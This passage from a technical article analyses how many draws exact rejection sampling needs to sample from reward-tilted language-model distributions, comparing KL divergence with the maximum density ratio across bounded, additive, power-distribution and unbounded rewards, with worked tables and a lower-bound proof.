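d KL/ds = m + s · V − m = s · V.

*Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves the formula for KL with a bounded reward and concludes that KL never falls as the tilt strengthens. D∞ never falls either, because the target's mean reward m cannot exceed r_max. The slope of D∞ is greatest at s = 0 and shrinks as m rises towards r_max, whereas the slope of KL starts at zero.

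In the one-in-a-million example, m = t and V = t(1 − t), so D∞ rises at rate 1 − t and KL at rate s · t(1 − t):

- At s = 5, D∞ rises by 1.00 nat per unit of s, and KL by 0.0007.
- At s = 10, the rates are 0.98 and 0.21.
- At s = 15, they are 0.23 and 2.7.

Nearly all of the increase in D∞ comes while solutions are still a small part of the target. Most of the increase in KL comes within a few units of s around 13.8, as the solutions' share of the target grows from a few percent to nearly all of it. Both approach the same limit, log(1/p) = 13.8 nats.

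For a weak tilt, the derivatives at s = 0 determine the cost. If m₀ and V₀ are the base model's own mean reward and reward variance, then

D∞ ≈ s · (r_max − m₀) and KL ≈ s² · V₀/2.

Under a weak tilt, D∞ thus grows linearly in s, while KL grows only quadratically. The weak-tilt expression for D∞ is also an upper bound at every s, because the slope can only shrink as s grows, and it is often tighter than the range bound. In the toy case, where the base model's mean reward is 0.5, it gives exp(1.5) = 4.48 draws instead of 7.39. Popoviciu's inequality gives a corresponding bound for KL. A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so with a reward range of w, KL is at most s² · w²/8.

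For small s, the rejection rate grows linearly with s, while the KL divergence grows quadratically. At s = 0.1 in the one-in-a-million example, the sampler rejects almost one draw in ten, even though the KL divergence is about 0.000000005 nats, too small to detect with any realistic number of samples.

When the high score is rare, the quadratic formula for KL soon becomes inaccurate as s grows. At s = 5 it gives 0.0000125 nats, but the true value is nearly 50 times larger. The formula assumes the variance stays at its starting value, but while solutions are a small part of the target, their share and the variance both grow by a factor of e with each unit of s. Zhou and colleagues compared the exact and approximate expressions on responses to mathematics and programming problems from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with rewards between 0 and 1. Integrating the variance over s reproduced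 the exact values to within about a millionth, while the weak-tilt approximations were substantially off from s = 2 onwards.

They had to leave out prompts whose 48 responses all received the same reward, because the variance was zero. This happened for 106 of 128 prompts with Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If all 48 responses fail, they can't show whether the model never succeeds or succeeds once in a million runs. The calculation gives a KL divergence of zero at every temperature, but in the one-in-a-million case the true value at s = 20 is 13.8 nats.

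### What halving β does

Halving β doubles s, and the effect on the acceptance rate depends on the starting value of s. The table adds two other rewards to the one-in-a-million example. One is a 0/1 reward on which the base model scores 1 half the time. The other comes from a simulation by Ortega and colleagues, which draws uniformly from a million options whose rewards are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1.

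| Reward | Change in 1/β | Expected draws | KL (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0/1, base pass rate 50% | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.05 to 1.10 | 0.0012 to 0.0050 |
| 0/1, one in a million | 5 to 10 | 148 to 21,552 | 0.0006 to 0.19 |
| 0/1, one in a million | 10 to 20 | 21,552 to 998,000 | 0.19 to 13.77 |
| 0/1, one in a million | 20 to 40 | 998,000 to 1,000,000 | 13.77 to 13.82 |
| Squares between 0 and 1 | 10 to 20 | 19 to 39 | 1.9 to 2.6 |

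At a weak tilt, halving β doubles the small number of extra draws and quadruples the KL divergence. As long as the range bound is nearly exact, halving β squares the number of draws, so 148 becomes about 22,000. Once solutions dominate the target, halving β again adds almost no draws, because the sampler already rejects nearly every failure.

The squares behave differently because their scores fill the interval up to the ceiling. The sampler accepts options that score within roughly β of the top, and halving β halves the fraction of options in that band, so the number of draws doubles. Ortega and colleagues likewise report that search effort is roughly proportional to 1/β. The target's rewards lie about β below the ceiling on average, so D∞ − KL is close to 1 and exp(KL) underestimates the number of draws by a factor close to e, as it does for best-of-N with large N. The number of draws would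 level off only when β became comparable to the gap between the best and second-best scores, about two millionths here.

The huge shortfall in the one-in-a-million example therefore comes from the large gap between the rare response's score and all the others. If a bounded reward's scores instead thin out gradually towards the ceiling, exp(KL) can still be a fair guide to the number of draws needed.

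### Shifting and rescaling the reward

Adding the same constant to every reward and to B does not change the acceptance rate, because the constant cancels against Z. This is why only differences between rewards appear in the bounds and derivatives above. The one-in-a-million table therefore also applies when failures have reward 7 and solutions have reward 8.

Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect on the tilt as dividing the temperature β by c, because the tilt depends only on the ratio r/β. Madhow and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1 without loss of generality. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) does the same for diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise in steps. Ortega and colleagues stretch the rewards around β · log Z and change the temperature to match, which leaves both the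 acceptance rate and the maximum value of the objective unchanged.

The number of draws needed therefore depends on the scale of the reward as well as the temperature. Liu and colleagues mostly use β = 0.5, which looks mild next to the values in the tables, but their reward can vary by several points because it is the log odds that a reward model prefers the response to a baseline response. A response preferred 99% of the time has a reward of 4.6, against 0 for one preferred half the time. At β = 0.5, that difference is equivalent to a 0/1 reward at 1/β = 9.2. If the base model produced the better response once in a million draws and otherwise gave responses preferred half the time, an exact sampler would need about 9,700 draws.

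For 0/1 rewards, Dymetman recommends choosing the fraction t of successes wanted in the target and calculating β from it. A target with 90% successes requires β = 0.23 if the base model's success rate p is 10%, and β = 0.45 if it is 50%. At a base success rate of 90%, no tilt is needed. The expected number of draws is t/p, which gives 9, 1.8 and 1 in these three cases. For the one-in-a-million problem, the same target needs β = 0.062 and 900,000 draws. The calculation requires the base success rate, which Dymetman suggests estimating from a batch of base-model samples. For the one-in-a-million problem, that batch would have to contain several million responses.

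## Rewards that add up over a long response

When a reward adds up over many parts of a response, the top score can be rare just because the response is long, whereas in the one-in-a-million example it is rare because the problem is hard. Suppose a response has m independent parts, such as the answers to m unrelated questions, and the base model gets each part right half the time. The reward is the number of correct parts, and β = 1.

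For a single part, the normalising constant is (1 + e)/2 = 1.859, which has a logarithm of 0.620. The target gets the part right with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731. The formulas for the two divergences then give

D∞ = 1 − 0.620 = 0.380 and KL = 0.731 − 0.620 = 0.111.

When a response has m independent parts, the base probability and exp(r) are both products over the parts, so the density ratio of the whole response is the product of the parts' ratios. The log of the expected number of draws and the KL divergence are therefore both m times their values for one part. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that Rényi divergences of every order, including infinity, add up over independent parts. The expected number of draws is exp(0.380m), or about 1.46^m, while exp(KL) is about 1.12^m.

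| Parts | Expected draws | exp(KL) | Factor by which exp(KL) is too low | Perfect responses in the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 73% |
| 10 | 44.7 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1,994 | 9.2 | 217 | 1 in 526 |
| 50 | 177 million | 257 | 692,000 | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 65,800 | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 4 × 10¹³ |

Both sample counts grow exponentially with length, but at different rates, so their ratio grows exponentially too. Each extra part multiplies the ratio by 1.31, so it doubles every 2.6 parts. The general formula for D∞ − KL gives the same result, because the maximum reward is m and the target's mean reward is 0.731m, a gap of 0.269m.

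### Where the log density ratio lies

A response with k right parts has a log density ratio of k − 0.620m. Under the target, k has a mean of 0.731m and a standard deviation of 0.443√m. The log density ratio therefore has the same standard deviation and a mean of 0.111m, which is the KL divergence. Only a response with every part right reaches the maximum of 0.380m. The distance from the mean to the maximum grows in proportion to m, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √m, so the maximum moves further into the tail, from 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for 20 parts to 4.3 for 50 and 6.1 for 100.

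With 50 parts, about 19 out of 20 target responses score between 30 and 42, and none of these has a density ratio above about 60,000. The expected number of draws is still 177 million, because the bound has to cover a response with all 50 parts right. Most draws are bad, since the base model's average score is only 25, but the sampler also rejects many responses that are typical of the target. A score of 37 comes up about once in 3,200 draws, and the sampler keeps such a response with probability exp(37 − 50), or once in 442,000. If it kept more of them, responses with all 50 parts right would be too rare in the output.

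Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, analyze nearly the same example. Importance sampling keeps every draw and weights it by its density ratio to estimate averages under the target. For sums of N independent 0/1 parts, they find that the required number of draws is the exponential of N times the per-part KL divergence, up to a term of order √N in the exponent. A rule based on the variance of the estimate would give exp(0.194m) draws in the example above, or 16,000 for 50 parts, and they consider such sample sizes unnecessarily large. An estimate can be accurate without the responses that the target almost never produces, which is also why about exp(KL) draws are enough for approximate sampling when the log density ratio concentrates.

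*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the exp(KL) threshold is informative only under that condition, which is met here only slowly as the number of parts grows. For 50 parts, the log density ratio has a mean of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3.1, so a change of one standard deviation changes the density ratio by a factor of 23. For 5,000 parts, the mean is 555 and the standard deviation is 31.

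Lowering the temperature brings the number of draws the sampler needs and the exponential of the KL divergence closer in ratio, as it did for a single 0/1 reward, but both become enormous. At β = 0.2 and 50 parts, the sampler needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ draws, and the exponential of the KL divergence is 1.5 × 10¹⁴, about 5 times lower. The target is then close to the base model restricted to perfect responses, which the base model produces about once in 10¹⁵ draws.

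### Which rewards behave this way

Sums over reasoning steps, separate checks, or tokens can grow like this. The growth depends on the gap between the ceiling and the target's mean reward widening with length, not on the parts being independent or the base model failing half of them. A better base model slows the growth without stopping it. If it gets each part right 99% of the time, the sampler needs an average of only 1.4 draws for 50 parts, but 567 for 1,000 parts, where exp(KL) is 14.

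Strong dependence between the parts can remove the effect. Suppose the base model is equally likely to understand the task and get all 50 parts right or to misunderstand it and get them all wrong. The reward can still reach 50, but half of all draws are perfect responses, so by the ceiling bound the sampler needs at most two draws on average.

A response's log-probability under a language model is the clearest additive case, because it is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A token's surprise is minus its log-probability. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves that in a long generated text, the average surprise per token is close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens, even when each token depends on all earlier ones. Total surprise therefore grows roughly in proportion to length, unless the model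 becomes nearly certain of its next tokens. The average entropy can still differ from one text to another, so two long responses to the same prompt may have very different log-probabilities per token.

When the reward is a single bounded score for the whole response, the limit on the average number of draws doesn't grow with length. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) gives a response to a school mathematics problem a reward of 1 if its final number is correct and 0 otherwise. With β = 1, the range bound limits an exact sampler to 2.72 draws on average. Longer problems may lower the base model's success rate, but they can't raise the average above that bound.

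Averaging a summed reward over its parts also keeps its maximum from growing with the number of parts, but it weakens the tilt. If the reward in the 50-part example is the fraction of right parts and β stays at 1, the sampler needs 1.64 draws on average, but the target gets only 50.5% of the parts right, compared with 50% for the base model. Recovering the original target requires β = 1/50, which brings the expected number of draws back to 177 million. Wang and colleagues score responses by log-likelihood averaged over tokens, to avoid a length-related bias, but then fit weights as high as 35 to these averages. For a 100-token response, a weight of 35 on the average equals a weight of 0.35 on the sum, so averaging has not really removed the effect of length.

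If the parts of a response are independent, the target distribution is a product over the parts, so a sampler can accept or reject each part separately. This takes 1.46 × 50 = 73 draws of single parts, instead of 177 million draws of the whole response. In a language model, however, early tokens affect which later ones are likely, so tilting each part separately doesn't account for its effect on later rewards. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) proves that without a good estimate of how partial responses will turn out, every sampler that works prefix by prefix needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with length in the worst case, even for approximate samples.

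### The power distribution

One additive reward comes from the base model itself and needs no human judgement. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) propose sampling from the power distribution, in which a response has probability proportional to π0(y)^a, where a is a power greater than 1 and not the acceptance rate. This sharpens the base model, making likely responses more likely and unlikely ones less likely. They reason that if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model in this way, sampling from the sharpened distribution should have the same effect without training.

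The power distribution is a reward tilt, because

π0(y)^a = π0(y) · exp((a − 1) · log π0(y)).

The distribution proportional to π0(y)^a is π0 tilted by the reward log π0(y) at temperature β = 1/(a − 1). The temperature is 1 for a = 2 and 1/3 for a = 4, a common choice in this literature. Wang and colleagues show the same equivalence for an objective that also contains an ordinary reward, where the solution is proportional to π0(y)^a · exp(r(y)/β).

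A probability never exceeds 1, so its logarithm never exceeds 0, and B = 0 is a valid bound for every language model and every prompt. With this bound, the sampler keeps a response with probability π0(y)^(a−1), which the model can calculate from its own token probabilities. The acceptance rate is the base-model average of that quantity,

Σ_y π0(y)^a.

For a = 2, this is the probability that two independent draws are identical. Its negative logarithm is the collision entropy, the Rényi entropy of order 2. If the collision entropy averages 0.3 nats per token, it totals 30 nats over 100 tokens, and the sampler needs e³⁰, or about 10¹³, draws on average for each response. At the same rate, a 1,000-token response would take about 10¹³⁰ draws.

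*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a sampler for models that can generate samples but can't compute their probabilities. To sample from the power distribution for a whole number *a*, it takes *a* draws and returns the result only if all of them are identical. The expected number of draws is *a* divided by Σ π0(y)^*a*, so for *a* = 2 it needs twice as many as the sampler above. Although the paper applies the method to short chunks of tokens rather than whole responses, it still reports extremely high rejection rates for large *a*.

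Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a follow-up to *Reasoning with Sampling* that shares its main title, call exact sampling from the power distribution intractable because of its normalising constant. Rejection sampling doesn't need that constant for any tilt, and it is impractical here only because it takes too many draws.

### What the most likely response would save

Much of this cost comes from the loose bound. If p_max is the probability of the most likely response, the tightest bound is log p_max, and the expected number of draws becomes

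p_max^(a−1) / Σ_y π0(y)^a.

For a = 2, knowing p_max therefore reduces the number of draws by a factor of 1/p_max. This saving is always large when the collision entropy is 30 nats. The sum of squares is at least p_max² and at most p_max, so p_max lies between e⁻³⁰ and e⁻¹⁵, and the number of draws falls from 10¹³ to between 1 and 3.3 million. One draw is enough if all responses are equally likely, because the power distribution is then the same as the base model. The sampler with B = 0 still rejects about 10¹³ draws in this case, although it could have accepted any of them. The number of draws is close to 3.3 million if a single response contributes almost the whole sum, because the target then consists almost entirely of that response and the sampler has to keep drawing until it appears.

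For an intermediate case, suppose a response has 150 tokens and the model chooses each one independently, picking one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The collision entropy is 29.8 nats, and the most likely response has probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁷.

| Power a | Draws with B = 0 | Draws with B = log p_max | exp(KL) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 84 million | 31,000 | 87 |
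| 2 | 8.5 × 10¹² | 1.2 million | 21,000 |
| 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.1 million | 6.1 million |

As with a rare high score, the number of draws levels off near 1/p_max (7.3 million) only with the tight bound. The collision entropy is easy to confuse with the ordinary entropy, which is 48.8 nats here. Estimating the acceptance rate for a = 2 from the log-probability of typical draws gives about 10⁻²¹. The true rate, 10⁻¹³, is much higher because most accepted responses are unusually likely.

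A search that always extends the most likely unfinished prefix finds p_max, the probability of the most likely response. Choosing the most likely token at each step can miss that response, and a bound below p_max would make the output inexact. Every prefix the search extends has probability at least p_max, and prefixes of the same length have a total probability of at most 1, so the search extends at most 1/p_max prefixes of each length, which is 7.3 million in the example. It needs to run only once per prompt. If the user stops it early, the probability of the next prefix it would have extended is still an upper bound on p_max, though a looser one.

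If tokens were independent, sampling each one at a lower temperature, which raises its probabilities to the power a and renormalises them, would give exactly the power distribution with no rejections. In real models the two distributions differ because each token also affects what can follow. Suppose that a model starts with A or B with equal probability, that A has only one continuation and that B has 100 equally likely ones. At a = 2, low-temperature sampling still chooses A half the time, while the power distribution gives A a probability of 99%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu show that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for sequences of two tokens.

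In practice, researchers use approximate sampling methods. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) examines one that extends a population of partial responses token by token, weights them and periodically resamples. The logarithm of each weight is a sum over tokens, and its variance grows linearly with length. With 64 partial responses and a = 4, the effective number of responses fell to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. Another method estimates the effect of a token by averaging over sampled completions, but the terms in the average differ by hundreds of nats, so the largest one determines the result.

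Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, and the fine-tuned models came much closer to it than these samplers did. The accuracy gains were noisy and depended on the model and the task. A variant of best-of-N that periodically keeps the most likely partial responses achieved most of the samplers' gains. The study found little evidence, at least for reasoning tasks, that sampling more exactly from this target is worth the extra computation.

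## Rewards with no ceiling, or an unknown one

Sampling from the power distribution takes very many draws, but a valid bound always exists because a log-probability can't exceed zero. A reward model trained on human preferences usually outputs a single number with no built-in upper limit. Exact rejection sampling requires that a bound exist and that the user know it before sampling starts. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) point out that these conditions often fail when the proposal is a language model.

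### A Gaussian reward

Suppose the rewards of base-model responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The tilt multiplies the density, which is proportional to exp(−r²/(2σ²)), by exp(r/β). Completing the square shows that the result is another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of σ²/β. The normalising constant is exp(σ²/(2β²)), so

KL = (σ²/β)/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

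For σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the target's mean reward is 2, the KL divergence is 2 nats and exp(KL) is 7.4. The density ratio of a response with reward r is exp(2r − 2), which has no maximum:

| Reward r | Density ratio at r | Base responses above r | Target responses above r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.4 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 2 |
| 4 | 403 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 44 |
| 6 | 22,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 32,000 |
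| 8 | 1.2 million | 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in a billion |

For any envelope constant the user picks, some responses have a higher density ratio, so D∞ is infinite and no exact sampler of this form exists. D∞ remains infinite even under a weak tilt such as β = 100, where the KL divergence is only 0.00005 nats. Finite Rényi divergences at finite orders don't rule this out. By the closed form for tilts, the divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence, which is finite for every α but grows without limit as α increases.

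The online textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* states that the ratio of the target's density to the proposal's grows without limit if the proposal's density falls to zero faster. Shifting a Gaussian to the right is enough to cause this. Eikema and colleagues give an example with Poisson distributions (the standard distributions for counts of random events), where the target has a mean of 11 and the proposal has a mean of 10. The ratio at a count of x is 1.1^x/e. This target is the proposal tilted by the count itself, at 1/β = log 1.1. Its KL divergence from the proposal is only 0.048 nats, so exp(KL) is 1.05, but exact rejection sampling is impossible because the ratio has no upper bound.

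### An exponential tail

A Gaussian tail falls so quickly that the tilted target exists at every temperature. When the tail falls more slowly, the target itself may not exist. Let the rewards be positive with density θ · exp(−θr), so that θ is the rate at which the tail falls. After the tilt, the density is proportional to

exp(−(θ − 1/β) · r).

If 1/β is at or above θ, this expression doesn't shrink as r grows. The normalising constant is infinite, and no probability distribution has these proportions. If 1/β is below θ, the target is an exponential distribution with the lower rate θ − 1/β, and

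KL = (1/β)/(θ − 1/β) − log(θ/(θ − 1/β)).

With θ = 1 and 1/β = 0.5, the tilt raises the mean reward from 1 to 2. The KL divergence is 1 − log 2 = 0.307 nats, and exp(KL) is 1.36. The density ratio exp(r/2)/2 is unbounded, so D∞ is infinite again. This time the divergence of order 2 is also infinite, because it depends on the normalising constant at twice the tilt strength, 1/β = 1, and that constant is infinite. As 1/β rises to 0.9, exp(KL) reaches 810, and at 1/β = 1 the tilted distribution does not exist.

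This limit depends only on the upper tail of the reward distribution. It is the same for any reward whose probability of exceeding r falls off like exp(−θr). If the tail is heavier than every exponential, as with a power law, the tilted target does not exist at any positive tilt strength.

The target could easily fail to exist with the reward that Liu and colleagues use, the log odds that a response beats a baseline. Suppose that for some prompt the estimated win probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The log odds then exceed r with probability 1/(1 + e^r), which is an exponential tail with θ = 1. At their usual setting of β = 0.5, 1/β is 2, which exceeds θ, so the target would not exist. Real win probabilities may not be spread evenly, but a user who ran the sampler on a finite batch of responses would get output whether or not the target existed.

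### A ceiling that nobody knows

A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses. One of them has the highest reward, so the reward ceiling r_max is finite, and the target and a valid envelope constant exist at every temperature. The infinite values above come from replacing a finite list of rewards with a smooth curve.

The list is too long for this to help much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 500, there are about 10²⁵⁰⁰ responses of the maximum length. Unless the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens, every one of them has a positive probability, including gibberish unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If every response had an independent Gaussian reward with σ = 1, Faria and Smith's approximation for the highest of n Gaussian draws would put the highest reward at about 107. At β = 0.5, the exact sampler would need about 10⁹²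 draws on average.

The bound must cover the response with that reward, even though nobody will ever draw it. If its base probability were 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, its share of the target would be about 10⁻⁴⁰⁸, and removing it would change nothing that a user could observe.

Evidence from real reward models supports the Gaussian shape only in the middle of the distribution. Faria and Smith scored many independent responses to the same prompt with three reward models. The scores from each model formed two humps, which a mixture of two Gaussians fits well. Their plots show 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. They suspect the two humps arise because preference training separates good responses from bad ones, and they attribute the Gaussian shape to the central limit theorem. That theorem describes the bulk of the distribution of a sum of many random terms but gives little information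 about its far tail. By their approximation, the best of 1,024 Gaussian draws is only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so these data can't show the distribution's shape further out.

The tilt depends heavily on that unseen part. Faria and Smith show that, for a hump with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tilt moves the mean by σ²/β and multiplies the hump's weight by exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). If two humps are centred on 0, one with 95% of the responses and σ = 1 and the other with 5% and σ = 2, then at β = 0.5 the small hump makes up 95.5% of the target. A modest error in estimating the small hump's width would change most of what the sampler should return.

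### Bounds from the network, and clipping

The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final layer, and no function bounds the result. The number format sets a limit, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for standard 32-bit numbers, but this is too large to be useful. In many networks the magnitude of the final layer is limited, so a user could calculate a tighter bound from the weights. That bound may still be too high, because it covers the worst combination of numbers the layer could hold, which may not occur for any text. At β = 0.5, a bound 20 points too high multiplies the expected number of draws by 2 × 10¹⁷.

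Clipping the reward creates a usable bound. The user picks a number c, replaces every reward above c with c, and sets B = c. The sampler is then exact for a different target, in which responses that scored above c keep the same proportions to one another as in the base model. In the Gaussian example, clipping at 5 affects only the 0.13% of the target above that score, and the sampler needs an average of about 3,000 draws per accepted response.

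Setting the bound B too low has exactly the same effect as clipping the reward at B. The sampler keeps a response with probability exp((r − B)/β) if its reward r is below B and always keeps it otherwise, which are the correct keep probabilities for the clipped reward. In the toy case with B = 1, the sampler treated the excellent response as another adequate one.

Squashing passes the reward through a smooth function with a limited range, such as the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1. It preserves the ranking of responses but changes the differences between all of them, not only those near the top. The sigmoid turns the log odds of Liu and colleagues back into the win probability, and the range bound at β = 0.5 then guarantees at most 7.4 draws on average. For a response that wins 99.9% of the time and one that wins 90% of the time, the tilt multiplies the odds in favour of the better response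 by 12,300 under the original reward, but by only 1.2 under the squashed reward. Lowering β to about 0.01 restores the factor of 12,300 for this pair but raises the range bound to about 10⁴¹.

### The highest reward so far

A common remedy for an unknown ceiling is to use the highest reward seen so far. Statisticians used this approach about two decades before it was applied to language models. *Empirical supremum rejection sampling* (Caffo, Booth and Davison, 2002) runs the ordinary algorithm but replaces the envelope constant with the largest density ratio among the candidates drawn so far, updating it after every draw.

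Their argument compares this sampler with an exact one that uses the same candidates and the same random numbers. The running maximum is never above the true one, so the acceptance probabilities are never too low. The approximate sampler therefore accepts every candidate the exact one accepts, and sometimes more. If the outcomes are discrete, the largest ratio is finite, and some outcome attains it, the approximate sampler accepts only finitely many extra candidates. A language model with a length limit meets these conditions.

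The proof relies on the sampler eventually drawing the outcome with the largest ratio. If the base model produces that outcome with probability p_max, the chance that the i-th output is wrong is at most (1 − p_max)^(i−1). Summing over i, the expected number of wrong outputs is at most 1/p_max. If p_max is 10⁻⁵⁰, this bound is 10⁵⁰, so the number of errors could be finite and still include every output anyone will ever generate.

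In the one-in-a-million problem with 1/β = 20, solutions make up 99.8% of the target. Until the sampler draws its first solution, its bound is 0, the highest reward so far, and it accepts every draw. On average it returns about a million failures first, with an acceptance rate of 100%, which would normally indicate an easy target. After the first solution, the bound is correct and the sampler is as slow as exact rejection sampling.

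Caffo and colleagues found the same dependence on the proposal in a simulation. They drew from the distribution of a hidden variable in a small regression model, using two proposals for which they could compute the true maximum. With a proposal that an exact sampler accepts over 85% of the time, errors were rare after a handful of candidates. With a proposal that an exact sampler accepts 2% of the time, the approximate sampler wrongly accepted an average of 7% of the first 100 candidates, or about seven wrong acceptances for every two correct ones. Adding a safety margin, calculated from the gap between the two highest ratios so far, cut wrong acceptances to 1% of candidates but caused about as many wrong rejections. The margin assumes that the log ratio is a smooth function with a single peak, and there is no reason to expect this of rewards over text.

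They also propose a test for an infinite maximum, which fits a standard tail distribution to the largest log ratios and checks whether the tail is heavier than exponential. Log ratios from a Gaussian or exponential reward don't have such a tail, so the test isn't designed to detect either of the cases above, although both have an infinite D∞. A reward with a heavier-than-exponential tail would have no tilted target.

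Caffo and colleagues recommend the method for large samples and say that it doesn't carry over to drawing a single value. But a language model user typically wants only one response, or a few, to each of many prompts. Each prompt has its own ceiling, so the running maximum has to start again for each one.

### Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization

Liu and colleagues use the idea to make training data. Their method, Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), draws responses that should follow the tilted target, has a reward model rank them in pairs, and trains the language model on the rankings. They define the envelope constant as the smallest number that works for all responses not yet accepted, but this is expensive to compute, so they estimate it from a batch:

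1. Draw 64 candidates for the prompt and score them.
2. Find the highest reward among the remaining candidates.
3. Keep each remaining candidate with probability exp((r − highest)/β), and take the kept ones out of the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 8 kept responses.

The best remaining candidate always passes, so each round yields at least one response. The procedure always uses 64 generations to produce 8 responses, however far the target is from the base model. At β = 0, it returns the 8 highest-scoring candidates.

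The theorem guarantees samples from the target only as the number of candidates goes to infinity. With 64 candidates, the output is biased towards the base model. Best-of-N can't make any event more than N times as likely, and by the same argument, a response picked at random from the 8 chosen out of 64 is at most 64/8 = 8 times as likely as a fresh draw to belong to any given set. In the Gaussian example with β = 0.5, the density ratio exceeds 8 for every reward above 2.04. Since 48% of the target lies there, no rule for choosing 8 of 64 candidates can produce enough of those responses.

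Removing accepted responses from the pool shifts the results in the same direction. If one candidate scores ten points above all the others, the tilt over those 64 candidates would return it nearly every time, but RSO returns it once and fills the other seven places with weaker responses. RSO also tilts a sharpened and truncated version of the base model, because Liu and colleagues draw candidates at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. This favours likely text, which may score higher or lower.

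As training data, the responses worked well. Liu and colleagues trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer questions helpfully. They compared three sources of training pairs and had a larger model, PaLM 2-L, judge the results against reference texts. The human raters compared the three trained models directly:

| Source of training pairs | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue | Raters' first choice, summaries | Raters' first choice, dialogue |
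| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing human comparisons | 67.7% | 24.0% | 21% | 15% |
| Samples from the base model | 69.0% | 39.6% | 10% | 22% |
| RSO | 71.9% | 41.0% | 48% | 31% |

The gain on summaries doesn't come just from having more candidates, because training on all 64 base-model samples gave a win rate of 68.8%. A β of 0.5 did better on summaries than 0, 0.05 or 5, as scored by the reward model used in training, so a moderate preference for high-scoring responses made better training pairs than either extreme. The experiments didn't measure how far the kept responses were from the tilted target, and the benefit doesn't depend on their being exact samples.

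### Averaging over prompts

Even if the ceiling is known for every prompt, the average number of draws over prompts can be infinite. Flamich and Theis (2023), in *Adaptive Greedy Rejection Sampling*, found this in a problem from data compression, where a sender helps a receiver draw a sample from a distribution that only the sender knows. In the simplest version, the target is a Gaussian with variance 1 and mean m, the mean itself varies from case to case as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proposal is the overall distribution of samples, a Gaussian with variance 2. The proposal is wider than every target, so each density ratio has a maximum, and the expected number of draws for a given m is

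√2 · exp(m²/2).

The expected number of draws is 1.4 for m = 0, 10 for m = 2 and 127 for m = 3. In half of all cases it is below 1.8. Averaging over cases means weighting by the density of m, which is proportional to exp(−m²/2). The expected number of draws grows as exp(m²/2), so the two exponentials cancel. Every interval of m of a given width then contributes the same amount, and the average is infinite. Flamich and Theis prove that the average is also infinite for any number of dimensions and any variances. They then widen the proposal, which makes the average finite but the message slightly longer. In this example, raising the proposal's variance from 2 to 3.4 gives the lowest average, 2.4 draws.

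Prompts can vary in the same way. Suppose a filter keeps only correct answers, and the base model's pass rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the prompt. The expected number of draws for a prompt is the inverse of its pass rate. Across prompts, this number has a median of 2 but an infinite average, because the few prompts with tiny pass rates need so many draws. Averaging the acceptance rates hides this, since their mean is 50%.

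The average number of draws per prompt is finite for any finite list of prompts with nonzero pass rates, but it depends on the length of the list. With 1,000 prompts whose pass rates are evenly spaced from 0.001 to 1, the sampler needs 7.5 draws per prompt on average, and the hardest prompt accounts for 13% of all draws. With a million prompts whose pass rates are evenly spaced from 0.000001 to 1, the average is 14.4.

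## Whether a cleverer exact sampler can do better

The ordinary rejection sampler applies the same test to every response. A sampler could change its test from draw to draw, or use knowledge of the target to accept more at the start. Such changes can make most runs much shorter, but they cannot lower the average number of draws, because every exact sampler that uses independent draws from the base model needs at least exp(D∞) of them on average.

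### A lower bound for every stopping rule

Goc and Flamich (2024), in *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers*, prove a lower bound for samplers that draw responses independently from a fixed proposal, decide after each draw whether to stop, and return the last draw. The decision may depend only on the responses so far and on the sampler's own random numbers. If the returned response follows the target exactly, the expected number of draws is at least exp(D∞), the largest ratio of target density to proposal density.

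The proof is short. Let K be the number of draws and A any set of responses. To return a member of A at draw k, the sampler has to get as far as draw k, and that draw has to lie in A. Whether it gets that far depends only on earlier draws, so the two events are independent, and the probability of both is P(K ≥ k) · π0(A). Summing over k gives

π_β(A) ≤ π0(A) · Σ_k P(K ≥ k) = π0(A) · E[K],

because the probabilities of reaching each draw add up to the expected number of draws. So E[K] is at least π_β(A)/π0(A) for every set A. If A contains only the responses with the highest density ratio, the bound is exp(D∞).

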